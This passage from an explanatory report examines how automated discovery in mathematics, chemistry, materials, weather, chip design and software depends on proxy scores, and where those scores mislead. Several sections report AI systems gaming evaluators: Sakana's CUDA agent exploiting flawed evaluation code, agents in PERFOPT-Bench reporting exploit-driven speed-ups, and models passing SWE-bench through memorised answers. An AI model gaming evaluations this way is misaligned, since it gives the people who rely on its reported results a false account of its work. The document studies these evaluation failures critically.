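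Kirgis and colleagues are cautious about judging the reviewing model from this result. Both papers were bad, so a model that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. A proper test would need good papers too.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. However, the team repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw similar failures, and the reviewers' criticisms are specific. The result seems solid for these two papers, but two are too few to estimate how often agents would fail on others.

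Agents do far better when a project has a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues cite work by Wen and others (2026) in which parallel agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. An automatic test of the resulting model scored each attempt, and the agents did better than people in a limited comparison. This was real research, but someone had already decided what would count as progress, whereas the agents in the two rejected projects had to decide that themselves.

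### Is discovery confined to fields with evaluators?

Automated discovery can work even where a computer cannot reliably score the results. Aletheia's checker reads proofs in ordinary language and is often wrong, yet the search led to four apparently new results. People made up for the checker's errors by cutting 212 answers to 27 and then examining those closely, sometimes with the help of outside experts. An unreliable checker can therefore support discovery if it reduces the candidates to a number that people can examine. On present evidence, it cannot replace people over thousands of rounds of selection, because each round builds on whatever it let through before.

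Results from an automatic evaluator still require judgement. Li argues that passing a test does not determine how strong a claim the result supports. A program that passes its tests meets their conditions, but this usually does not show whether the program explains anything.

The more plausible worry is that evaluators influence which questions people choose. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employees predicts this, because effort goes to the task that pays, and automated search makes checkable questions much easier to attempt. There is some evidence of this in AI research. The forum post *tastybench toward measuring research taste in llm* notes that many benchmarks test engineering, while few test skills such as choosing which experiment to run. Kirgis and colleagues similarly note that most recent work on AI agents that do research concerns tasks with a fixed metric.

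*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) surveyed papers that claim AI-assisted progress on open mathematical problems and found that the problems overlap substantially with online lists, especially the Erdős collection. These lists offer short, self-contained questions with recognisable answers. They are also easy to find and attract publicity, so the overlap does not prove that researchers choose these problems because the answers can be checked.

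It is harder to say whether this does harm. Feng and colleagues believe that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult, and that the right expert could easily have settled nearly all of them. If so, the search took little away from other mathematics and did work that nobody had found time for. Experts did have to check the results, though, and they could have spent that time on questions that are on no list and have no evaluator. None of these studies measured whether researchers have given up such questions in favour of checkable ones.

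## Scores for molecules, materials and weather forecasts

Drug chemistry, materials science and weather forecasting all have scores that a computer can calculate, so a search can run without a person judging each result. But the scores cover only part of what people want. Chemists looking for a medicine score properties that medicines tend to have. In the search for useful new substances, materials scientists score whether a crystal should hold together. Forecasters often score the average error, although their aim is to let people know what weather may come.

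### Three scores for possible drugs

LogP measures how much more readily a molecule dissolves in oil than in water. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the molecule's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, to its concentration in water. Penalised logP subtracts one term for the estimated difficulty of making the molecule and another for rings of more than six atoms.

Most drugs taken by mouth have a logP below about 5, but the score has no upper limit. Software usually estimates logP by adding up contributions from the atoms, and each carbon in a plain chain, with its hydrogens, adds roughly 0.4. A chain of 100 carbons, which is a kind of wax, therefore gets a logP of about 40. It has no rings and looks easy to make, so the penalties hardly affect it. If its logP were really 40, one molecule in a glass of water would be in balance with 10^40 in an equal volume of octanol, and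 those would weigh over 20 trillion tonnes.

QED, the quantitative estimate of drug-likeness, avoids this because it has a maximum. It rates eight properties, such as weight, logP and the number of flexible bonds, by how typical they are of existing oral drugs. Each rating d lies between 0 and 1, and in its simplest form

QED = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₈)^(1/8).

One bad property lowers QED more than it would lower an ordinary average. Seven ratings of 1 and one of 0.01 give 0.56 rather than 0.88. But QED contains no information about any disease, so a molecule with an excellent score may do nothing in the body.

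Docking scores concern a particular disease. A docking program tries a molecule in many positions in a protein's pocket and estimates how tightly it would bind. Larger molecules touch the protein in more places, so they tend to get better scores whether or not they would make better drugs.

In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019), Philipp Renz and colleagues argued that scoring functions often miss relevant aspects of drug design, and that the usual metrics fail to detect the resulting mistakes. One demonstration was AddCarbon, a program that inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a set of notes on the work, AddCarbon gets near-perfect scores on widely used benchmarks for molecule generators. Those benchmarks reward molecules that are valid, new and similar to known ones, and a known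 molecule with one extra carbon meets all three criteria.

Renz and colleagues also tested searches guided by a model that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a protein. The follow-up paper *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* describes the design. The researchers split the known molecules into two halves and trained three models:

| Model | Training data | Role |
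|---|---|---|
| Optimisation model | First half | Guides the search |
| Model control | First half | Scores the results only |
| Data control | Second half | Scores the results only |

If a molecule really is active, all three models should tend to give it a high score. A high score from the first model alone suggests that the search has found a peculiarity of that model. If the model control also gives a high score but the data control does not, the peculiarity probably comes from the first half of the data.

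The searches produced molecules with high optimisation scores and low control scores. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* reproduced this on three proteins, with three search algorithms and ten runs of each, but traced it to inadequate predictive models. With suitable models, the gap between the scores closed. Agreement among three models still can't replace a laboratory test, because the models can share an error.

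### Molecules that nobody can make

These scores are useful only if chemists can make the molecule. In *The Synthesizability of Molecules Proposed by Generative Models*, Gao and Coley (2020) used ASKCOS, a program that works backwards from a molecule to plan how to make it from chemicals that can be bought. They counted a molecule as synthesisable if ASKCOS found a route.

ASKCOS was tested on existing collections before it was used to judge the results of any search. It found synthesis routes for 68.3% of molecules sampled from ChEMBL, a database in which many of the compounds have already been made or are on sale. The program therefore misses some routes, and 68% is a fairer baseline than 100%. It found routes for only 3.5% of molecules from a collection that lists possible structures exhaustively.

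Three search algorithms, starting from molecules in ChEMBL, then optimised 14 scores that each combined several properties. On the harder scores, ASKCOS found synthesis routes for only 30.2% of the top 100 candidates. In some cases it found none, so filtering the list afterwards would have left nothing. For generators that only imitated ChEMBL, it found routes for about the same share of molecules as for ChEMBL itself. Most of the loss in synthesisability therefore came from optimisation, which is consistent with the earlier point about omitted attributes.

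A full route search takes tens to hundreds of seconds of processor time per molecule. Gao and Coley therefore tried multiplying the original score by a quick estimate of how easy the molecule is to make. With SA_Score, which is based on a molecule's structure, the share with routes rose from 30.2% to 80.2%. With SCScore, an estimate learned from reaction data, it rose to 55.4%. (As a test of whether a route exists, SCScore did worse than simply counting the characters in the molecule's written formula.)

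The extra factor lowered the main score, for some tasks by more than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1. But this overstates the loss, since many of the higher-scoring molecules found without it had no known synthesis route. The best synthesisable candidate sometimes scored higher with the factor. For users who need only a few candidates, Gao and Coley suggest searching without the factor, discarding whatever can't be made, and repeating the search with the factor only if the remaining molecules score much worse than the discarded ones.

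Synthesis-planning programs also differ on which molecules can be made. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) trains a generator on feedback from a planning model, and notes that such tools have different reaction rules. One tool can reject a molecule that another has assembled from its own permitted reactions, even though neither has made an error. A search can learn only what one tool's rules allow, and the chemist who tries the recipe may disagree with those rules.

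### Computed scores and laboratory hits

Docking has had some of the largest direct tests. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) describes a screen of 1.7 billion molecules against AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria destroy antibiotics. The researchers tested 1,521 of them in the laboratory, compared with 44 from an earlier screen of 99 million molecules against the same enzyme. The hit rate in the larger screen was about twice as high, and molecules with better docking scores were more likely to bind.

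Docking scores carry information about which molecules will bind, but small tests measure it imprecisely. If 20% of the selected molecules bind, a test of 44 molecules will usually find a hit rate between 8% and 32%, and a test of 1,521 will usually find one between 18% and 22%. In the 2025 study, hit rates stabilised only once the sample included several hundred molecules, but many published hit rates are based on a few dozen.

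A hit is a molecule that binds to the target protein in laboratory tests. It may still be toxic, break down in the liver or never reach the right tissue.

### Stability as a score for crystals

For crystals, the usual score is the distance from the convex hull, which compares a compound's energy with that of competing compounds. Suppose two elements A and B form the known compounds A₃B and AB₃, each with an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom relative to the pure elements. A proposed compound AB has an energy of −0.35 eV per atom. That is lower than the energy of the pure elements, but a mixture of A₃B and AB₃ with the same overall composition has an energy of −0.40. Splitting into those two compounds would lower AB's energy, so AB lies 0.05 eV per atom above the hull and counts as unstable. At −0.45 it would count as stable.

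The score can change without any change in the candidate. If someone later finds a form of A₃B at −0.60, the mixture is at −0.50, and AB at −0.45 is no longer stable.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that used this score. A neural network predicted the energies of candidate crystals, and the team checked the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), a much slower calculation based on quantum mechanics. They then added the results to the network's training data. After six rounds, they had 2.2 million structures below the hull of the earlier databases. Only about 381,000 of these remained on the hull when it was recalculated to include the new structures. The paper describes this as a tenfold expansion of the stable materials known to humanity.

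The share of proposed structures that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80%. A structure passed if DFT calculations matched the network's prediction, whether or not anyone had made the crystal. To check DFT itself, Merchant and colleagues recalculated some of the simpler compounds with a more accurate version, and 84% remained stable.

They also found that 736 of their structures matched crystals that experimenters had made independently. These matches are evidence, but they don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many of the other structures experimenters had tried to make.

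### Known crystals in a new order

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) looked for compounds in the GNoME lists that were novel, credible and useful. They found little evidence of any that were all three.

Their main complaint is about atoms that are nearly interchangeable. Terbium and samarium have the same charge and almost the same size in many compounds, so in a real crystal they usually occupy the same kind of site at random. The DFT calculations require a definite atom at every position and model the crystal at absolute zero, so they put terbium on one set of sites and samarium on another, and the result looks like a new structure. One GNoME entry, TbSmSeO₂, is probably a known structure type with the two metals mixed.

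As a rough estimate, randomly mixing two metals in equal parts lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per mixed site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.076 eV. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are on mixed sites, so the reduction is about 0.030 eV per atom. The score leaves out this term, which is nearly three times GNoME's final prediction error of 0.011 eV per atom.

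Cheetham and Seshadri also drew ten entries at random from the full list of 384,870 and matched every one to a structure already in the main database of inorganic crystals. The sample is small, so even if a quarter of the list had new structures, ten draws would miss all of them about 6% of the time. Their statistics on the whole list are stronger evidence. Artificial ordering makes crystals less symmetrical, and the four most common symmetry types in the list, which account for about a third of all entries, lack a centre of symmetry. Such types are rare among known crystals.

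The score did not measure usefulness. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in minute quantities, and about 23,500 more contain other highly radioactive elements. Together they make up about 11% of the list. Merchant and colleagues had picked out 528 promising lithium conductors for batteries. The two chemists objected that these contain elements that let lithium move easily but tend to break down at the voltages a battery needs.

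They did credit the method with proposing sensible overall compositions, and thought the list probably included some strikingly new compounds. The evaluator could incorporate much of their criticism. A filter for radioactive elements takes one line of code, and a rule that treats near-identical metals as the same would remove many false novelties. Calculating the effects of disorder properly is much harder because existing methods are too slow for hundreds of thousands of crystals.

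### What the robot laboratory made

The A-Lab at Berkeley seemed to supply the missing experimental test. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how its robots mix powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software then fits the X-ray pattern to infer which compounds are present. If the target makes up less than half of the product, an algorithm proposes another recipe. The paper's original version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

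Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. Of the 36 products they list as full successes, including two made with human help, 35 had at least one of these problems:

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The fit to the X-ray data was too poor to rely on | 18 |
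| The structure in the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already on record | 3 |

The case of Mg₃NiO₄ shows how such an argument works. The predicted structure had magnesium and nickel on separate sites, which should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21°, but the peak was missing. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms changes evenly from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product had a spacing of 4.203, which corresponds to about 26% nickel, and Mg₃NiO₄ requires 25%. The laboratory had made a powder of the right composition, but it was an ordinary mixed oxide that chemists have studied for years.

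Five other products were probably known variants of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Szymanski and colleagues replied in an *Author Correction* published in 2026 that they had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and they changed the text accordingly. They also refitted the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes (not the same 36 that Leeman's group listed). The other four were inconclusive. They removed another compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

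In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the point about novelty. The two groups still disagree more about identification, partly because they ask different questions. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the product is an ordered or partly disordered version of it, which is a reasonable test of whether a robot can follow a plan. For Leeman and colleagues, a disordered product is a failed prediction, because the ordering is often the only thing that would make the compound new. Reviewers checked the refitted data after publication, which makes the 63% more credible as a measure of the robot's work.

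Across the A-Lab's 57 targets, computed stability had no clear relation to whether synthesis succeeded. Every target was already on the hull or within 0.01 eV of it, and differences that small are comparable to the errors of the calculation. This suggests that stability is more useful for screening out unstable candidates than for ranking the rest. Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow, which can't be inferred from the energy of the final crystal.

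One failure came from an error in the calculated energy of a competing compound. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced LaMnO₃ instead. Chemists make LaMnO₃ routinely, but DFT had put it 0.12 eV per atom above the hull. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would not have looked stable.

Disorder has remained a problem since the first generation of systems. Microsoft's generative model MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new compound, and experimenters then made a disordered version of it. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the compound they made was already known and was in MatterGen's training data.

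### Why squared error blurs a forecast

Weather forecasters can easily find out what happened, but they can still choose a score that favours the wrong kind of forecast. Suppose a storm of strength 10 is equally likely to strike town A or town B, and the other town will be calm. A forecast gives a strength for each town, and its score is the sum of the squared errors.

A forecast of 5 for both towns always has a squared error of 25 + 25 = 50. A forecast of 10 for A and 0 for B has an error of 0 if it is right and 100 + 100 = 200 if it is wrong, an average of 100. The first forecast scores better, although it describes weather that never occurs. Anyone who needs to prepare for strengths above 8 would wrongly conclude from it that both towns are safe.

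This is a general property of squared error. If the outcome y has mean μ, a forecast f has an expected squared error of

E[(y − f)²] = Var(y) + (μ − f)²,

which is smallest at f = μ. A model trained on this score learns to forecast averages. A day ahead, the possible outcomes are so alike that their average still looks like real weather. Ten days ahead, the average of many possible storm tracks is a broad smear. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023), trained on squared error, has this weakness, although it was more accurate on most measures than the leading conventional forecast of its time.

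### Scoring the whole range of outcomes

The forecaster in the example knows that each town has a 50% chance, but neither forecast shows this. A scoring rule for probabilities is called proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe.

The Brier score, the oldest well-known example, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the storm comes and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

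q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

and lower is better, so honesty (p = q) is the best policy. Leaving out the squares would ruin this. The expected score would be q + p(1 − 2q), and a forecaster who believed in a 30% chance of a storm would do best to state 0%.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the idea to quantities such as wind speed. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y,

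CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from F. The first term penalises distance from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, so that a forecaster who is unsure has no reason to pretend otherwise. If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the ordinary absolute error.

| Forecast for towns A and B | Expected squared error | Expected CRPS, both towns |
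|---|---|---|
| 5 at both | 50 | 10 |
| Storm at A | 100 | 10 |
| 50% chance of 10 at each, otherwise 0 | – | 5 |

The honest forecast wins clearly under the CRPS. But the CRPS is calculated for each town separately, so it doesn't measure whether the forecast reflects the fact that exactly one town will be hit. A system that tossed a separate coin for each town would also get 5, even though a quarter of its scenarios would contain two storms and another quarter none. Scoring the combined strength at A and B separates the two forecasts. That total is always 10, so the honest forecast gets a CRPS of 0 and the coin-tossing system gets 1.25.

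A proper score can also give very little reward for including rare events. If the storm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a single town, a forecast that ignores it has an expected CRPS of 0.01000, and one that gives its true probability has 0.00999. The second forecast still scores better, but a training process could easily miss an advantage of a tenth of a per cent.

Recent AI weather systems produce an ensemble of separate scenarios instead of one average. In each scenario from Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024), every storm keeps a definite position. GenCast learned by removing noise from past weather data, and its developers used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) to evaluate it. They reported better scores than the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead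 time. ECMWF trained its own AI ensemble directly on a version of the CRPS and began running it operationally in July 2025.

Google DeepMind's FGN (2025) was also trained on the CRPS one location at a time, which seems to risk the coin-tossing problem. Its design helps to prevent this because all locations in a scenario share one small set of random numbers, so the model cannot easily generate each town's weather independently. The coherence comes from the generator rather than the score, much as AlphaEvolve tends to find elegant programs without any reward for elegance.

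### How quickly reality corrects the score

Every day, measurements from thousands of weather stations show how accurate the previous day's forecast was. If a score favours blurred maps, forecasters can see the blur within days and try another score. The A-Lab tested 57 crystals in 17 days, but the argument over what it had made lasted more than two years. It may take ten years to learn whether a drug candidate helps patients, and by then the chemists have usually moved on to other scores and diseases.

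Besides getting results quickly, weather forecasters have the advantage that their models don't affect which weather they are tested on. A search for molecules or crystals uses its scores to choose which candidates to test, so it favours those the scores overrate. A faster laboratory would therefore help chemists less than daily observations help forecasters.

Drug researchers partly make up for the delay with quicker tests of, for example, whether a molecule binds to a protein or harms cells in a dish. These tests take days or weeks and rule out many bad candidates, but each is also a proxy for the effect on a patient.

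## Scores for chip layouts, data centres and software

Engineers usually find out much sooner than drug researchers whether a design works. Software can calculate a chip's power use before the chip is made, and engineers can time a program by running it. But completing a chip design takes hours or days, and a search may try thousands of layouts, so many industrial searches rely on quicker scores. Even a direct measurement can mislead if it comes from only one machine or one set of inputs.

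### The proxy for a good chip layout

A chip can have hundreds of large blocks called macros, mostly memory, and millions of small standard cells that carry out its logic. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement learning system that places the macros. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

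The system minimised a proxy cost, which is a weighted sum of wire length, congestion and density. According to *Macro Placement by Wire-Mask-Guided Black-Box Optimization* (2023), shorter wires reduce delay and power use, congestion affects whether the wires can be routed at all, and density measures how much the blocks overlap. Researchers usually estimate all three with simple formulas:

| Part of the cost | Typical estimate | What it can miss |
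|---|---|---|
| Wire length | Width plus height of the smallest rectangle around each set of connected pins | Pins at the corners of a square with sides of 1 get 2, but joining them with horizontal and vertical wires takes at least 3 |
| Congestion | Each set's wires, spread evenly over its rectangle | Real wires crowd into the gaps between blocks |
| Density | Share of each grid square that blocks cover, counting overlaps twice | Two blocks on the same 30% of a square give 0.6, and so do two blocks side by side |

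Researchers combine these estimates in different ways. *MaskPlace* (2022), for example, minimises only wire length and treats the other two as constraints.

Designers judge a finished layout by its area, power and timing, which they know only after software has placed the standard cells and routed every wire. Timing has two common measures. Worst negative slack is how late the latest signal arrives, and total negative slack adds up the lateness of all late signals. If only one signal is late, by 0.2 nanoseconds, both measures are −0.2 nanoseconds. If a thousand signals are each 0.1 nanoseconds late, the worst slack is better, at −0.1 nanoseconds, but the total is far worse, at −100 nanoseconds.

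*See it to Place it* (2026) gives two reasons for scoring layouts by early estimates rather than final measures. The final measures also depend on every later design step, so they do not isolate the quality of the macro placement. Many academic test circuits also lack the data needed to calculate timing and power. These are fair reasons for using a proxy, but they do not show that the early estimates predict the final result.

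### How well the proxy predicts the finished layout

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) tested whether proxy cost predicts the quality of a finished layout. It used 30 layouts of a processor called Ariane, all with a low proxy cost, produced by Google's open-source version of its system. The study completed each layout with commercial design software and compared the ranking by proxy cost with the rankings by final area, power and timing. They agreed poorly, and the study concluded that relying on proxy cost as a target is "not a sound physical design strategy".

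With only 30 layouts, the test could miss a weak relationship, because the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of 30 items has a standard deviation of about 0.13. Testing only low-cost layouts also reduces the correlation, as looking only at the top-scoring candidates did in the example with normal errors. But an optimiser has to choose among low-cost layouts, so they are the right ones to test.

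Many later systems use an even simpler score: only the length of the connections between macros. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024) found that this score correlates only weakly with the final wire length, timing, power and area. An estimate that also included the standard cells predicted the final wire length very well.

*EGGPlacer* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.47 between the macro-only score and the final wire length among four settings of the same placement system, so layouts that scored better tended to end up with longer wires. An estimate made after further software had placed the standard cells did better, with an average correlation of 0.52 within each circuit.

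The study compared layouts of the same circuit because mixing circuits of different sizes can hide such a reversal. Suppose two layouts of a small circuit have estimates of 10 and 12 and final wire lengths of 22 and 20, and a large circuit has the same figures multiplied by ten. In both circuits, the layout with the lower estimate has the longer wires, yet the correlation between estimate and final length across all four layouts is 0.98.

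*PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) suggests that macro positions that minimise the estimated wire length can force wires to take detours. Its system never optimised wire length, but it often produced shorter wires by leaving room for them and following the flow of data. The benefit was smaller on two circuits where macros filled only 30.5% and 14.2% of the core, because later steps had more room to make up for a mediocre placement.

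These newer results do not apply directly to Google's proxy, which also counts connections to groups of standard cells, but they show that two scores called "wire length" can differ greatly in value.

### Markov's criticism and Google's reply

The dispute over the 2021 paper goes beyond the proxy. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells software for the same task, published a critique in 2023 and revised it in 2024. He argued that the paper left out data and details needed to reproduce it. He also argued that human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing (a much older search method) produced better layouts than Google's system, and that the commercial software was also faster.

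Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in November 2024 that the independent tests had not run the method as published. They said the testers had not first trained the system on other chip blocks, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too early. They also pointed out that Google had used layouts from the method in three generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. *Nature* had attached a warning to the paper in 2023, but in September 2024 it published an addendum from the team instead of a retraction.

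The reply is a reasonable answer to the claim that the system loses to older methods, since an undertrained system is not a fair test. It is a weaker answer to the finding about the proxy, because more training changes which layouts the system produces but not the proxy cost or final timing of a given layout.

The layouts have gone into real chips, so they were good enough to manufacture once engineers had completed the rest of the design. Other methods might have done as well or better on the same blocks, but outsiders cannot check this without Google's designs. The argument about the 2021 results remains unsettled, though newer papers are closer to the critics' view on the value of early estimates. *EGGPlacer*, for instance, recommends using its better estimate for intermediate checks and basing any claim about results on the final wire length.

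Scores from full routing can still be too favourable if researchers leave out failed runs. *See it to Place it* routed layouts of four circuits and averaged the results over three runs. Where the software could not route one of the runs, the average covers only the other two and so leaves out the worst result.

### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

Google has to assign incoming jobs to machines in its data centres. Suppose a machine has 10 processors and 10 gigabytes of memory. Two jobs that each need 5 processors and 1 gigabyte would use all the processors and leave 8 gigabytes stranded, because no job can use the memory without a processor.

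AlphaEvolve searched for a short function that rates how well each machine suits a waiting job. According to Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the system, the evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centres. The team tested the best function on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it did better than the existing one. Google put it into production, where it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The function had been in use for more than a year when AlphaEvolve was announced.

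The gain is equivalent to 700 extra machines for every 100,000. Nobody outside Google can check this figure, which is the company's own. But the procedure behind it is stronger than for most industrial claims, because Google says measurements after the launch confirmed the simulator's prediction. The score is also close to the final outcome, since both measure how much capacity jobs can use. Google preferred the function to a neural network partly because engineers could read it and predict its behaviour.

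### Renting cheap computers without missing a deadline

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling problem faced by cloud customers. Cloud companies rent out spare computers, known as spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the normal price but can take them back at any time. Each switch to another computer takes setup time. The goal is to finish a job as cheaply as possible without missing its deadline.

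The best published rule, Uniform Progress, keeps the job on a steady schedule. A job that needs 8 hours of work and is due in 10 hours should have completed 4 hours of work after 5 hours. If the job is behind, the rule takes any spot instance it can get. When setup takes 15 minutes and the instance disappears after 20, the job gets only 5 minutes of work done.

Cheng and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for a better rule and scored each candidate by its savings in the simulator from the original paper. A rule that missed any deadline was invalid. After 389 rounds, the search found a rule that tracks how long recent spot instances have lasted and, if there is time to spare, waits for a stable one. It saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average, and up to 16.7% more on individual workloads. The search took five hours and cost less than $20.

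The search used 30% of the recorded workloads, and the final test used the full set. Because the full set includes the workloads used in the search, this reduces the effect of overfitting but does not remove it. An improvement of 14% on those workloads and 4% on the rest would still average 7%. In another experiment, a search that used only one pattern of availability produced rules that did worse on other workloads. The reported savings come from simulation, and the paper describes no trial with paying jobs.

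Cheng and colleagues say the method suits problems with three properties:

- The change is confined to a small part of the system, such as a scheduler or a load balancer.
- It is easy to tell which of two solutions performs better and whether both still do the same job.
- Each evaluation is cheap enough to repeat hundreds or thousands of times.

They expect less success with protocols that coordinate many machines, or with arbitrary changes to a database's query plan, because there is no general way to verify that two plans give the same answer. They also claim, too optimistically, that performance problems "naturally admit reliable verifiers" because one can run the system and measure it. The failures they list include programs that perform well only on the tested workloads and programs that exploit the evaluator. In one of their own projects, some candidates scored highly without doing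 the full task.

### Speed-ups that disappeared

The best-known false speed-up came from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In February 2025 it announced that its AI CUDA Engineer, named after Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors, had made common operations on those processors 10 to 100 times faster. Users soon reran some of the code and found that it was not as fast as claimed, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited flaws in the evaluation code and said it would revise its results.

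Genuine speed-ups can also disappear. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined three benchmarks that ask AI agents to speed up real software. Each task has a reference solution, a known improvement that agents have to match. The researchers ran all 740 reference solutions three times on each of four types of machine.

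| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference always faster | Reference always met the benchmark's own rule | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

In total, 279 of the 740 reference solutions (38%) broke the rule in at least one of the 12 runs. Passing every run is a strict requirement, so a failure does not show that the improvement was imaginary. A solution with an independent 95% chance of passing each run would pass all 12 only 54% of the time. Most GSO solutions that failed were still faster than the original program in every run.

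SWE-Perf's timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks. But half of its reference solutions made their programs at most 0.03% faster, so an agent that matches one of them may have made no real improvement.

Chen and colleagues also found that scoring rules affect which agent looks best. Eight entries appeared in both GSO and SWE-fficiency, and the official rankings ordered 9 of the 28 pairs differently. In SWE-fficiency, an entry's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. A harmonic mean, for example, gives heavy weight to poor results. If an agent matches the reference speed on 99 tasks but reaches only a hundredth of it on one, the harmonic mean is about 0.5. That may suit a user who cannot tolerate a single very slow program, but it is a poor measure of the agent's typical performance.

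In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 optimisation tasks to seven agents, each a combination of language model and agent software, and looked for exploits behind results that seemed too good. They list seven exploits among the 84 pairings of agent and task, with apparent speed-ups of up to 493 times. The largest speed-up that passed their checks was about 23 times.

One such result can distort a whole ranking. If a program that is no faster is scored as 493 times faster, the geometric mean over 12 tasks rises by 68%. Cui and colleagues discarded the seven results and repeated the tasks under stricter instructions. Six of the repeats gave valid results, ranging from no improvement to a 13-fold speed-up, so an agent that uses an exploit is not necessarily incapable of real work.

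The seven cases are about 8% of the pairings, but Cui and colleagues do not present this as a rate. They ran each pairing once, a single expert reviewed the suspicious cases, and the search for outliers would miss an exploit with a modest effect. They also had trouble distinguishing exploits from legitimate tuning, since a program tuned for one company's data may be what that company needs. Their test is whether the speed-up would remain on other inputs of the same kind.

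Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, explain that the benchmark GSO times programs on hidden tests that use the software in various ways, whereas SWE-fficiency, another benchmark, times only the script that the agent received. Both check correctness separately. In their own GSO experiment, which checked each attempt against the affected tests, 53 of the 102 tasks had a build error or a failed test in the first round. By the fifth round, the number had fallen to five.

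### Tests that reject good programs

An evaluator can also wrongly reject a good candidate. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the standard test of AI coding ability. An agent sees the code and a description of a fault, but not the tests its repair must pass. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing the flawed ones.

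In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports a second look at 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that at least 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct repair does not need | 35.5% |
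| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description didn't give. In another, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one. Agents often repaired that fault correctly but failed the tests because they hadn't fixed the other two.

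The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were hard for o3. It corresponds to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. An agent that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would therefore score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

Some models solved flawed problems, and OpenAI found evidence that they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning used knowledge of a later version of the software to guess what the tests would require. Memorised answers can reverse a ranking. For example, a model that solves 95% of the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would score 79.4% overall. A model that solves only 90% of the sound problems but has memorised the answers to a third of the flawed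 ones would score 80.7%.

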